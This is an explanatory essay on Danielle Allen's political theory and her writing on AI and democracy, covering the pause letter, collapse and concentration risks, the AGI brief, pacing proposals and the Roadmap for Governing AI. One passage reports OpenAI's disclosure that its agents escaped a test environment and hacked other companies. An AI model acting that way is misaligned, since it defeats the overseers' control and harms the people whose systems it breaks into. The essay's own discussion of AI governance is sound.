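# Danielle Allen on artificial intelligence and democracy

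## Danielle Allen, the Harvard research groups and the political theory behind the commentary

Danielle Allen is a political philosopher at Harvard University who studies how citizens in a democracy come to share power, why institutions stop sharing it, and how to repair those institutions. Since 2021 Allen has also written and spoken about artificial intelligence (AI), arguing that it threatens democratic institutions but could also help repair them. Allen's main contributions to the debate are a public call in 2023 for a pause in AI development, the co-written paper *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, and a speech in Paris in 2025. All three draw on a theory of justice that Allen calls power-sharing liberalism and a view of technology known as plurality.

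### Posts and outlets

Allen holds one of Harvard's University Professorships. She also directs two research groups, according to Harvard University's page *Danielle Allen*. The Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation, at the Harvard Kennedy School, studies elections, institutions and public policy. The Democratic Knowledge Project, at the Graduate School of Education, develops civics courses for schools and colleges.

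Allen was worried about the information voters rely on well before generative AI. Allen wrote for the Washington Post from the 2007-08 presidential campaign until October 2024. In the resignation letter, Allen (2024) recalled starting there out of frustration that mainstream journalists were ignoring false rumors about Barack Obama's religion and birth certificate, although the rumors were moving the polls. Allen resigned after the paper's owner, Jeff Bezos, decided that it would stop endorsing presidential candidates. Allen reasoned that a well-argued endorsement takes nothing away from readers, who will judge for themselves anyway, and that a public exposed to so much disinformation needs to see good arguments.

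Allen is now a contributing columnist at The Atlantic and the founder and publisher of The Renovator, a newsletter on Substack. Allen writes in its introduction that the aim is to build the largest possible pro-democracy coalition, and keeps the essays free for that reason. The editorial board's policy allows authors to use AI as an aid, but they must disclose the use and check the facts, and the board will not run AI-generated images that purport to show reality.

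### The Safra Center, GETTING-Plurality and the Allen Lab

The AI work began at Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, which Allen directed from 2015 to 2023. The center credits Allen with founding the Justice, Health, and Democracy Impact Initiative there. In December 2021, that initiative and Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy published Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues' *How AI Fails Us* (2021), in which the plurality argument first took shape. Allen was one of the paper's seven authors.

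By early April 2023 the Safra Center had also launched a research network under Allen's leadership, as the Edmond J. Safra Foundation's *News of the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics* (2023) reported. The network is called GETTING-Plurality, short for "Governance of Emerging Technology and Technology Innovations for Next-Generation Governance through Plurality". In *Announcing New Research Network on the Governance of Emerging Technologies through Plurality*, the center asked its members to work out how democracies should govern new technology and to find ways of using it to govern better.

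Eric Beerbohm, another political theorist, took over the center on July 1, 2023. By that November, Isaac and Proctor (2023) described Allen as director of the Allen Lab in *Harvard Prof. Danielle Allen Shares Roadmap to 'Protecting and Renovating' Democracy*. GETTING-Plurality has since moved to the lab. According to the Ash Center's *Allen Lab* page, the network is central to the lab's work on technology and democracy.

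As of August 2026, the journal Daedalus still had an outdated author note beside *Our Common Purpose*, the introduction by Allen, Heintz and Liu (2026), that listed Allen as the Safra Center's current director. The center's *Faculty Associates* list gives Allen's term as 2015 to 2023, and in May 2025 its staff described Allen as a former director and current faculty associate in *Danielle Allen Participates in Debate at Harvard Faculty Club*.

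The Safra Center named Microsoft Research among the network's "impact partners", while the MINT Lab's *GETTING-Plurality Research Network* page uses the phrase "impact and support partners". In *Introducing the Plural Technology Collaboratory*, Weyl, Jain and colleagues announced a Microsoft research program on the same day as the Harvard network and described the two as allied. Microsoft still lists the network among its outside collaborators. This shows close collaboration but is not evidence that Microsoft funded the network. Glen Weyl, a co-author of Allen's and a member of the network, leads research at the Microsoft program, and other members work or used to work for the company. Readers may fairly keep these ties in mind when the network's members write about corporate power, though Siddarth and colleagues, some of them Microsoft employees, used the company's investment in OpenAI as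 their most extreme example of concentrated control.

### Power-sharing liberalism

Allen set out the theory in the book *Justice by Means of Democracy* (2023). It starts by distinguishing negative liberties from positive liberties. Negative liberties are freedoms from interference, such as freedom of speech, conscience and religion. Positive liberties are freedoms to participate, such as the freedom to vote, run for office or help steer one's community. In an interview with the political theorist Yascha Mounk, *Danielle Allen on Why Technocratic Liberalism Failed*, Allen argued that liberals of recent decades put negative liberties first. Participation did not seem to matter much to them as long as experts protected those liberties and delivered enough material welfare.

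Allen's case against this arrangement begins with human flourishing. *Justice by Means of the Administrative State*, a review of the book in the Michigan Law Review, traces the steps. Only individuals can determine what makes them happy, so a just society gives each person room to find out, which is private autonomy. People also live under common rules and have to bring their different ideas of a good life into some alignment, so they need a real part in making those rules, which is public autonomy. Only democracy offers this part to everyone on equal terms, so Allen concludes that full justice is possible only in a democracy. The reviewer in Commonweal explains the central step this way: every society opens some courses of life and closes others, so people with no influence over the rules lack part of the control over their own lives.

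A government therefore may not trade political voice for prosperity. A state could have able administrators who keep incomes high, protect free speech and redistribute generously, while its citizens have no say in the direction of policy. For Allen, this state is unjust however good the administrators' decisions are, because its citizens lack part of a flourishing life. A liberal who cares chiefly about welfare and non-interference could find little wrong with it.

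Allen also makes a more practical argument. In the Harvard Gazette's *Danielle Allen thinks our democracy needs renovation* (2023), Allen said that no society can secure rights for all while reserving power to a few, whether property owners, white men or technocrats. To Mounk, Allen gave the example of globalization, where experts overlooked the loss of dignity and control that many people were suffering. A defender of expert government can answer this argument by promising better data and more attentive experts, but that would not answer the argument from flourishing. That argument depends on what flourishing is, and the reviewer in The Dispatch's *Justice by Association* objects that Allen never makes this clear enough.

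Free people will form different groups and end up in different positions, and Allen does not want to prevent this. Under the book's test of "difference without domination", social differences are acceptable as long as they do not give one group control over another. Domination here includes the ability to interfere arbitrarily, even if nobody uses it, so a company that could shut people out of an essential service at will dominates them even if it never does so. In this theory, the purpose of the economy is to put citizens in a position to govern themselves, so Allen treats stable housing as a more important economic question than growth.

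Allen wants procedures that bring experts and laypeople together, and would have experts advise on the budget while the national legislature sets the direction. The Michigan review finds her reliance on healthy legislatures unrealistic, and argues that regulatory agencies, with the right reforms, could do more to put the theory into practice. This proposal supports Allen's theory but changes it substantially, because it returns much of the work to the kind of institution that critics of technocracy distrust.

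In *Setting the 2025-26 Agenda for the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation*, Allen praised the Utah Digital Choice Act, which gives people ownership of their data and requires platforms to let them take it elsewhere. She compares such laws to small turns of an ocean liner, which add up over distance. The law does shift power from companies to users, but mainly by making it easier for them to leave a platform rather than by giving them a say in how it operates.

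### Mounk's challenge

Mounk asked whether more participation would spread power. People who come to meetings tend to have more money, education and free time than those who stay away. Housing was the awkward case because Allen puts so much weight on it. In expensive American cities, environmental reviews and neighbors' objections are forms of participation, and they delay homes that other people need. This kind of participation can strengthen a class that already has more than its share of influence.

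Allen accepted much of this and blamed poor design. A good democratic procedure has to serve several values at once, such as inclusion and what Allen calls energy, the capacity to get things done. Reformers of the 1990s and 2000s added opportunities to object without thinking about energy. They also often left decisions at the wrong level. When a suburb decides on housing that affects a whole region, most of the people affected have no say, and moving the decision to a wider jurisdiction would give them one.

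That helps people whom the rules leave out, but it does less for those who have a formal right to take part and no time to use it. Allen proposed a "work-life civic balance" for them, such as a day off for elections or the right to work three-quarters time for a few years while serving in municipal office, without losing one's job. Allen also agrees with the "iron law of oligarchy", the claim that every organization drifts toward control by a few, and concludes that each reform will need another reform some generations later. Allen's example is party primaries. They opened up a process that party bosses had run in back rooms, but small, more extreme blocs of voters then captured them.

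The reply shows that Mounk's examples count against particular procedures but not against the value of participation. It does not yet show that better procedures work. Allen told Mounk that the science of democratic design is weak because it has been neglected, and that the Harvard labs are still trying to learn which mechanisms are more efficient.

### "How AI Fails Us" and the idea of plurality

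Plurality applies a similar suspicion of concentrated power to technology. It is the view that human and machine intelligence come in many kinds, and that technology should complement people and help them cooperate across their differences. Weyl and colleagues credit Audrey Tang, who served as Taiwan's digital minister, with making the idea prominent. It has been part of Allen's work since the 2021 paper she wrote with Siddarth, the economist Daron Acemoglu, Weyl and three others.

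They criticize the aims and spending of the leading laboratories, which they call "actually existing AI", after the phrase "actually existing socialism". They read the stated goals of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI group as a program to build machines that match and then surpass people, make those machines autonomous, and leave the direction of the work to a small number of engineers.

Siddarth and colleagues deny that there is a single scale of intelligence, which one would need in order to say that a machine has matched or surpassed humans. Believers in general intelligence often cite theoretical results such as the Church-Turing thesis, which concerns what any general-purpose computer could compute in principle. Siddarth and colleagues reply that these results leave out how long the computation takes. Within any finite period, one design may be vastly better than another at one task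 and worse at the next, so the ranking depends on the task.

This is a good argument against a single ranking but a weaker one against general-purpose systems, because a machine with very uneven abilities can still be useful, or competitive with people, across much of the economy. In 2023 Weyl and colleagues themselves wrote that models such as GPT-4 might become a general-purpose technology comparable to electricity.

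The economic objection applies whatever the nature of intelligence. While a machine is far worse than people at a task, employers keep the people, and improving the machine does no harm. As the machine nears human level, it starts to replace workers, possibly for only a small gain in productivity. The authors therefore think that laboratories that use human parity as their benchmark are aiming at the least productive point. They contrast this with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. Computers were already better than people at that task, and the predictions help medical researchers with work they still do themselves.

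The paper relies on research by Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo for evidence. Between 1947 and 1987, new technology created tasks for American workers about as fast as it eliminated old ones, and labor's share of income held steady. After that, it eliminated tasks faster than it created them. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the rise in wage inequality in the decades after the mid-1970s. Siddarth and colleagues acknowledge that this automation did not use what people now call AI. The figures show how replacing workers can affect wages, but they apply to current AI only by analogy.

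The objection to autonomy starts from the idea that people solve problems through conversation, institutions and shared memory. If intelligence is social in this sense, a machine that pursues a fixed goal without human input loses the means to correct itself. It becomes prone to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once someone optimizes it. Social media companies, for example, maximized clicks and other engagement, which are easy to count but correlate poorly with customers' satisfaction, and this favored outrage. The authors prefer limited systems, closely tied to people who can notice such failures.

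They argue that centralization follows from the other two aims, because a system looks more autonomous the fewer people it seems to need. Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI, which had a staff of about 150. The authors calculate that this was roughly as much capital per person as the Soviet state planning agency controlled in 1975. The comparison is deliberately harsh, and its serious point is that central planners lack the local knowledge of the people whose lives they arrange.

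Their alternative has three principles. Technology should complement existing human abilities (complementarity), people should help set its goals as well as reach them (participation), and different approaches should build on one another (mutualism). They cite precedents in personal computing, notably the work of Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which demonstrated windows and the mouse in 1968 as ways to extend human intellect. They also cite Wikipedia and Taiwan's online platforms for public deliberation, which they say more than half of the country's 24 million people have used.

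### Adding to abilities and replacing workers

Selcuk Gultasli asked Allen about the paper in *Prof. Allen*, a 2026 interview for the European Center for Populism Studies. Allen said that human and machine intelligence are both multiple. The Safra Center had been more cautious in 2023, when it wrote of the plural nature of human and "(possibly)" artificial intelligence. Allen's example of a better kind of technology was Zoom, which they were using for the interview, because it lets people see across thousands of miles without replacing anything they did before. The 2021 paper had used video conferencing as the same kind of example.

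The example works for abilities but is less secure for jobs. Zoom did not replace anyone's eyesight, but a video call can replace a business trip, and with it some of the work of hotels and airlines. One good lecturer can teach several campuses by video, which may leave another lecturer without a post. A coding assistant helps the programmer who uses it, but may also let the employer avoid hiring a second one. Whether a tool complements or replaces people can't be determined from its design alone, because it also depends on which people one counts and what employers do with the time it saves.

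Siddarth and colleagues concede that they have no empirical measure of the overall value of the plural approaches, since existing research programs do not try to measure it. They point to separate successes and ask for further study. But these successes cannot show that money spent on plural approaches does more good than the same money would have done in the laboratories they criticize. Acemoglu (2026) continues the economic argument in *Do We Need to Redirect AI*, questioning the presumption that markets choose the right direction for technology, because so many of its costs and benefits fall on people outside the transaction. This is a reason to doubt the present direction, but it does not establish which tools a government should support instead.

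When an AI tool helps some workers and displaces others, somebody has to weigh the gains against the losses. Under power-sharing liberalism, the people affected make that decision, with advice from experts. Mounk's question about who turns up applies to AI as much as to housing, and the workers most at risk may be among those with the least time to attend.

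## The 2023 call for a pause and the warning about collapse and concentrated power

Institutions, like workers, can run short of time. This was the theme of Allen's Washington Post column *The next level of AI is approaching. Our democracy isn't ready*, published on April 26, 2023, six weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most advanced language model. Allen (2023) doubted that American democracy could govern such systems and backed a public call to pause the training of stronger ones.

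### The case for a pause

Allen's argument starts with the designers of the US Constitution, who expected distance to restrain dangerous factions because people who shared an extreme view lived far apart and had to go through elected representatives to reach the wider public. Social media lets them find one another and speak to everyone directly. AlterNet's *'I'm worried': Harvard professor explains why AI technology could imperil democracy* quotes Allen as writing that social media had "knocked a pillar out from under our democratic institutions".

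In Allen's view, reformers had only begun to look for a replacement. Her example was ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference, which gives candidates a reason to be acceptable to voters outside their base. Generative AI arrived before reformers had made much progress, and Allen expected it to help bad actors spread misinformation faster.

National newspapers, radio and cable television had weakened the effect of distance long before social media, and distance had also slowed movements that few people today would call dangerous, such as the campaign against slavery. But Allen's conclusion requires only that the old restraint no longer works and that nothing has replaced it, even if social media did only part of the damage.

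Allen did not oppose the technology, and wrote that a healthy democracy could put it to good use, defend itself against people who misused it and plan for the economic upheaval. She said she signed the open letter because she worried that the country was not ready to do this, in a passage reprinted by the Genetic Literacy Project. That reason would hold even if the models always did what their owners wanted. A Washington Post newsletter (2023) quoted her wish for "a breather for some collective learning" and her objection to letting a few engineers set the direction for all of humanity, a complaint that "How AI Fails Us" also makes.

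The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had published the letter in March. As Fortune (2023) reported, its more than 1,100 signers asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be verifiable but did not explain how to verify it, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The institute added in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on the market.

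Allen also recommended three short-term measures. The government should invest in third-party audits, so that outsiders would know what models can do and what data goes into them. It should speed up the writing of standards, building on the work of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It should also look into "compute governance", which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, in its summary of the column, explains as regulating the use of the enormous amounts of energy behind the models' computing power. This last measure might have filled the letter's gap on verification, because large training runs need large data centers, which are hard to hide.

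A government could start on all three without a pause. In Allen's account, a pause would also give a democracy time to learn to govern the technology and to "experiment with using some of these new tools to improve governance".

### Deliberation about AI, and with it

Allen had described such experiments earlier that month in an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, which Hudson quotes at length in *Danielle Allen and Ezra Klein on A.I. and Deliberative Democracy*. One was vTaiwan, a consultation process that combines online and face-to-face stages. It uses Polis, software that lets participants write short statements and vote on one another's. Allen wanted tools like this to improve representative government, not replace it.

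Klein asked about "alignment assemblies", in which members of the public would say what they want from AI systems and their governance. Divya Siddarth, lead author of "How AI Fails Us", was setting them up through the Collective Intelligence Project. Allen, who was advising the project, called the assemblies one of the most important things then happening, because they could collect public input faster than governments could. They also had to reach people in many parts of the world quickly. Allen expected the next generation of ChatGPT by the end of 2023, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

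Klein asked Allen whether people without technical training would make bad decisions about technical things. She answered that an assembly's first job is to decide which values should guide the technology, and that experts cannot do this for the public. If an assembly wants to know what is going on inside a system and the engineers reply that systems of this kind do not allow it, Allen sees that reply as the start of the work. The two sides might then look for a different design or consider calling a halt.

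This division of labor is sensible when the dispute is about values. But many disputes about AI are about forecasts, such as how likely a model is to help someone carry out an attack, and people with the same values disagree about those. The assemblies also had no authority to call a halt, and a laboratory could ignore their advice.

### Collapse and singularity

In January 2024, Allen and Glen Weyl published a fuller account of the danger, *The Real Dangers of Generative AI*, in the Journal of Democracy. It describes two threats, collapse and singularity. Collapse is the failure of the shared information and identity systems on which democratic decisions depend. Singularity is their word for a concentration of unaccountable power in a few firms or states, though the term usually means the point at which machine intelligence runs beyond human control. They see little difference between control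 by a small, uniform elite and control by self-propagating machines, because in both cases a single will would organize everyone's life.

Misinformation is only part of what Allen and Weyl mean by collapse. An election needs an accurate list of citizens, and officials identify people by something they are (a fingerprint), know (a secret) or have (a key or a document). Generative models pose little threat to fingerprints taken in person, but they can imitate documents, faces and voices, and work out secrets from scraps of public information. Sherlock Holmes could easily guess the name of someone's elementary school, and Allen and Weyl ask what happens when criminals can buy the same skill cheaply.

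Privacy is at risk for a similar reason. Most people's secrets are safe because good investigators are rare and expensive. If software does the work for almost nothing, a government can watch opposition groups that need to plan in private. Citizens also need some common facts to act together, and personalized content can leave them without any. Allen and Weyl cite Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*, where the lower classes receive digital entertainment that prevents them from organizing, while the ruling elite all read the same printed newspaper.

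Both the funding and the design of AI systems could lead to singularity. A single training run for GPT-4 reportedly cost at least $100 million, and OpenAI had only a few hundred employees. Allen and Weyl compare OpenAI with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs on a similar budget, adjusted for inflation, but with a vastly larger staff. That project had one limited goal and then disbanded, whereas OpenAI plans to sell its technology in most parts of the economy for a long time. Its engineers' decisions also take effect more directly than those of even a dictator, who has to work through layers of bureaucracy. If much of a country's information passes through a few systems, a would-be autocrat needs to capture only those systems.

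### Why the remedies conflict

The obvious ways to prevent collapse are to put the new technology under central control or to slow its development. Allen and Weyl warn that both can concentrate power, partly because a slowdown may let authoritarian states take the technical lead. The obvious way to prevent singularity is to release models openly, so that no company or government controls them. But forgers and propagandists would get them too, making collapse more likely. Authoritarian governments have an easier problem because they already have concentrated power and need only avoid chaos.

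Allen had supported a slowdown in her column of the previous April, but nine months later she co-wrote an essay that counts slowdowns among the things that can concentrate power. The two positions are consistent if every leading laboratory stops, including those in authoritarian countries. The letter called on all laboratories to stop, but there was no means of checking that they had, so the careful ones might have stopped while the others went on.

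Allen and Weyl sort responses into retreat, containment and mobilization. Retreat means relying less on digital communication and more on meeting in person, which leaves the digital world to authoritarian governments. Containment means detecting and labeling what AI produces, for example with watermarks, and restricting its harmful uses. Containment works against determined bad actors only if nearly everyone adopts it, and its rules tend to leave development to a few companies. Allen and Weyl prefer mobilization, which means using AI and modern cryptography to strengthen democratic institutions.

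They start with identity. The US government created the Social Security number for one program, as a compromise with Republicans who opposed a national identity number. It became the country's general proof of identity anyway, although people give it out too often for it to stay secret. A zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic method, could confirm that a person is old enough to vote without revealing anything else. Estonia already runs its public services on a secure digital identity system, with legal penalties for misusing the data. This is good evidence that a democracy can build such a system, but weaker evidence that generative AI would improve it.

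Allen and Weyl point to Polis and Community Notes on X as tools for shared information, since both identify statements that people with different outlooks can accept. They also cite AI companies' experiments with public control of AI itself. Anthropic used Polis to gather public views on the written principles that guide its model Claude, and the revised version showed less bias against disabled people. Allen and Weyl hope that new practices will earn legitimacy outside government first, as local self-rule did in the American colonies before independence. They leave open how opinion gathered this way should be weighed against the votes of legislators who represent geographic districts.

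### What happened in elections

The 2024 elections were an early test of the warning about misinformation. In *Os reais perigos da IA para a democracia*, the Portuguese edition of another Journal of Democracy essay, Jackson and Woolley (2025) describe chatbots that imitated politicians, networks of fake news sites and videos in which dead leaders endorsed candidates. Yet they conclude that cheap, fast content did not help propagandists much, because the internet was already full of content and persuading people of what they already believe takes no advanced technology.

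This counts against the most immediate fear in the column. It is weaker evidence against the rest of the argument, because a study of persuasion does not measure identity fraud or surveillance. People can also be hurt even when an election's result does not change. For example, people made fake sexual images of women who were running for office. Jackson and Woolley themselves expect serious damage over years or decades, as politicians rely on AI estimates of public opinion instead of contact with voters and chatbots draw readers and income away from news organizations.

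Allen and Weyl also give an example that should worry supporters of mobilization. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which governed how internet providers treat traffic, and received 22 million. About a third came from automated accounts that telecommunications companies had created, and another third came from a single computer science student. Online consultation is useless unless the organizers know who is taking part, so Allen and Weyl are right to put identity first.

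By the 2026 midterms, voters were consulting chatbots. Hillary Lehr, a policy fellow at the Allen Lab, covered this use in a field report that the Ash Center published in late October. Allen's column had warned about misuse by bad actors, but a chatbot can also give voters false information when the company behind it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

### Falling back on people one knows

In the 2026 interview with Gultasli, Allen predicted that people would respond to unreliable information by trusting those they actually know. Anyone who has used AI tools learns how easily they can manipulate others, and this gives some protection. But general distrust will make it harder to share a trusted message with a large public. Allen said that communications technology had made a big world small, and that the world is about to become much bigger again.

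Allen offered no data for this forecast, and the voters who consulted chatbots before the midterms do not fully fit it. If it is right, the result will be close to the retreat that Allen and Weyl thought inadequate in 2024. People may become harder to fool with fake videos, but their friends can still pass on false rumors. For some people, the trusted network will be the like-minded group that worried Allen in the column.

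Allen sees ways to rebuild trust on a larger scale. She mentioned work by Aviv Ovadya, Luke Thorburn and others on algorithms that reward people for bridging opposing views. She also blamed American law for exempting social media platforms from the defamation liability that newspapers bear. She thinks an algorithm that decides what people see is doing an editor's job, and that the law should treat it that way.

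### Should democracies allow AGI at all?

*AGI and Democracy* (Lazar and Pascal, 2024), a policy brief from Allen's lab, addresses a more basic question than how to prepare for AI. It is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system that can perform any human cognitive function at least as well as the median person. The cover is dated March 2023, but the text looks back on that year, and an earlier version, *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (Lazar and Pascal, 2024), appeared in February 2024. Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alex Pascal worked on AI and democracy policy in the Biden White House.

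Lazar and Pascal argue that a few companies have no right to decide for everyone that AGI should exist. They consider guardrails necessary, but think the public should first decide whether it wants AGI at all. Societies have refused a technology before, as with human cloning. If the public agrees to AGI, Lazar and Pascal want close democratic oversight and a well-funded public alternative to private development.

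Making AGI obedient would not satisfy them. A system that is better than people at most tasks would probably be better at governing too. Officials would let it enforce rules, then write them, and finally choose society's priorities, and each step could look reasonable. Human supervision would not prevent this, because decades of research on automation show that people are bad at stepping in at critical moments when a machine normally does the work.

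This directly challenges the hopes in Allen and Weyl's essay, where they welcomed the companies' experiments with public input. Lazar and Pascal accept that these experiments have led to some improvements, but they distinguish input from control, since a company that invites comments still decides which questions to ask. They expect investors to win when the public interest conflicts with the return on tens of billions of dollars. Allen has good reason to agree, because in her theory of justice, people should have a share in power and not merely a hearing.

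Lazar and Pascal have a harder time explaining how a refusal would work. If one democracy votes against AGI, companies elsewhere can still build it. Allen and Weyl's warning about giving up the lead to authoritarian states applies more strongly to a permanent ban than to a six-month pause.

### From pausing to pacing

The laboratories did not stop in 2023, but by the summer of 2026 many of their employees wanted a way to slow down. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training. He added that developers might have to pace their work so that society had time to "harden", which is close to Allen's reason for wanting a pause.

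A week later, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that those who signed included senior executives. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted a way to slow down later, not a slowdown now. Their request was milder than the letter Allen had signed, but it addressed that letter's weakness, which was that it demanded a verifiable pause before anyone knew how to verify one. In September, the state lawmakers behind three frontier AI safety laws went further, calling in a letter (New York State Assembly, 2026) for the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework immediately.

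In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. He instead proposes legislation that includes outside audits, the first of Allen's measures from 2023. The essay also announces that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model act as its developers intend).

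In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown, because making the risk very small would take many years. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland doubts that an American slowdown would be enough.

Even a long pause would do little for democracy if institutions did not use it. What they have done since 2023 gives a rough idea of how they might have used one. Lazar and Pascal wrote in early 2024 that other companies had "barely" surpassed GPT-4. Governments therefore had most of a year before much stronger systems reached the public, longer than the six months the letter sought. Some governments acted in the following years. Besides the three state safety laws, California now has a state-run program for public deliberation and, as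 the Ash Center reports, a new law meant to make it last.

The wider repair Allen hoped for has not happened. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites figures from V-Dem, a project that scores countries on how democratic they are. By 2024, the level of democracy that the average person in the world experienced had fallen to its 1985 level. This decline suggests that time alone repairs very little, though the figures do not show that AI caused it or that a pause would have prevented it.

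The length of a pause also has to suit the task. A company may be able to secure its models in six weeks, and a standards agency could do useful work in six months. Changing how a country votes, the repair that mattered most to the column's argument, takes years. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. A pause could instead last until institutions had finished specified tasks, but then a deadlocked legislature could hold up the technology indefinitely, and someone would have to judge when the tasks were done. Anthropic makes that judgment itself for its own delay. The signers of the 2023 letter had written that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

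## The Roadmap for Governing AI and the later case for political reform first

If elected governments are to make such decisions instead, they need agencies, staff and some idea of what they want from the technology. *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024) proposed all three. The Allen Lab released the paper as a preprint in January 2024, the same month as Allen and Weyl's essay on collapse and singularity. The journal *AI and Ethics* published the final version in 2025, with a seventh author, Omoaholo Omoakhalen. The preprint lists 16 recommendations, while the journal abstract gives the number as 17.

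### Steering technology as well as limiting harm

Allen and her co-authors began by comparing what governments were already doing. The European Union sorted uses of AI by risk, and the United Kingdom left oversight to its existing regulators. Japan wanted AI to help with social problems such as an aging population, and had no law directly restricting it. China required generated content to reflect "socialist core values". The United States combined protection of rights with national security and economic competition. The Roadmap argued that the democracies' frameworks protected individuals reasonably well but gave a society little help in deciding what it wanted the technology to do.

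"A Roadmap for Governing AI" argues that technology should advance human flourishing as power-sharing liberalism understands it, which includes a say in the common rules and enough economic power to use that say. A regulator who accepts this has to ask whether a product injures anyone and also whether it leaves people able to take part in public life. A government has to pay for useful technology that companies have no reason to build. Allen and her co-authors think consumer demand can justify a product with minimal risks but not a dangerous one. They liken products that offer convenience in exchange for people's understanding of what is going on to autocrats who offer prosperity in exchange for freedom.

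Flourishing is a broad enough goal that opponents can adopt it too. In a January 2025 order, President Trump made it US policy to sustain the country's "global AI dominance in order to promote human flourishing", according to Mondaq's *White House Advances Development of New Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*. The order also revoked earlier AI policies that the administration saw as barriers to innovation. The Roadmap differs from Trump's order in its insistence on participation and shared economic power, so those parts most need defending.

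### The bail example

The paper distinguishes two kinds of risk, using the example of software that helps judges decide on bail. If developers train the software on records that reflect racial bias, its predictions will repeat the bias. This is a capabilities risk, because it comes from what the system itself does. Judges may also hand over more and more of their decisions to the software. The public may then stop seeing the court as legitimate, and the court may grow weaker. This is an interaction risk, because it comes from how people and institutions use the system.

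The distinction is useful because fixing one problem may not fix the other. If a developer removed the bias and made the predictions more accurate, judges would have a better reason to defer to them. To keep its judges in charge, a court would have to change its own procedures, perhaps by requiring judges to explain each decision without citing the score. A laboratory can't find out by testing the model before release how a tired judge with a long list of cases will use it.

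The two risks are not always so easy to separate. The biased records came from earlier decisions by police and courts, so even the capabilities risk comes partly from outside the software. If judges follow the predictions, their decisions may also supply the records for the next version. A regulator would need to study the software and the court together. Allen and colleagues do ask developers to evaluate both risks during training, before release and afterward.

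The Roadmap found the EU's AI Act better at protecting individuals from particular uses than at dealing with these wider effects. It also found that the Act lacked a strategy for harms that might emerge as systems became more powerful. This second criticism is now out of date, because the Roadmap, as it acknowledges, relied on an early draft, and the final law added duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

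### Present harms and future catastrophes

When the paper appeared, one camp in AI policy was focused on harms that had already happened, such as biased policing software and privacy violations. Another wanted governments to prepare for disasters that might threaten all of humanity, and policymakers were trying to balance the two. Allen and colleagues call this a false dichotomy and say the problem is how to organize the work. Existing agencies can handle discrimination and unsafe products, while a new agency or task force watches for dangerous capabilities.

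This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a government can worry about only one of them, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on each. Both agencies would compete for the same money and the same few engineers, and the right division depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is. The authors write that the second camp has "taken cues from science fiction" and gives priority to unlikely disasters. Someone who saw a serious chance of extinction within a decade would want a much larger new agency than the authors do.

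Some measures also reduce one danger while increasing another, as Allen and Weyl found with open release. The Roadmap calls for a global accord against "unregulated release to open source". Such an accord would make small companies and poorer countries more dependent on a few large developers, so even well-run agencies could continue to disagree about whether to support it.

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, built a tool for comparing AI policies and concluded that no such comparison can be free of value judgments. They cite climate policy research in which small changes in the weight given to each goal greatly changed the conclusions. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, the common good, and the democratic deficit in AI governance*, criticizes a tendency to deny that AI governance is political and to take a "technocratic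 shortcut". That criticism applies to the claim that this dispute is merely organizational, but not to the whole Roadmap, whose last task is to strengthen public control over the agencies. On Allen's own theory, the public should set the priorities through its legislature before anyone draws up the organizational chart.

### Six tasks and who would carry them out

Existing agencies, which already enforce laws on discrimination, labor and consumer protection, would be mainly responsible for mitigating harm. Each would need an office with AI expertise and ethics researchers, modeled on the Innovation Lab at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. For low-risk apps, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could help set up an independent certification board with industry support. Developers would classify their own products as low-risk,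 and a regulator would routinely audit the list of those products. The plan depends heavily on these audits because every developer has a reason to choose the lowest-risk category.

The Roadmap calls for an AI regulator to detect and control emergent capabilities, the new abilities that appear as models grow more powerful. The regulator would license the laboratories that develop such models and set criteria that a model must meet before release. The Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security would run their own evaluations, and the Department of Energy would invest in public computing power so that the government would not depend on the companies it was checking.

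The paper describes this regulator inconsistently, as a free-standing body in one passage and as the Department of Commerce in another. SCSP (2023), a technology policy group, had listed the advantages of each approach. A new agency can build up expertise and catch problems that fall between departments, but it is slow and expensive to create and may struggle to hire. An office in an existing department can use the staff and legal powers already there.

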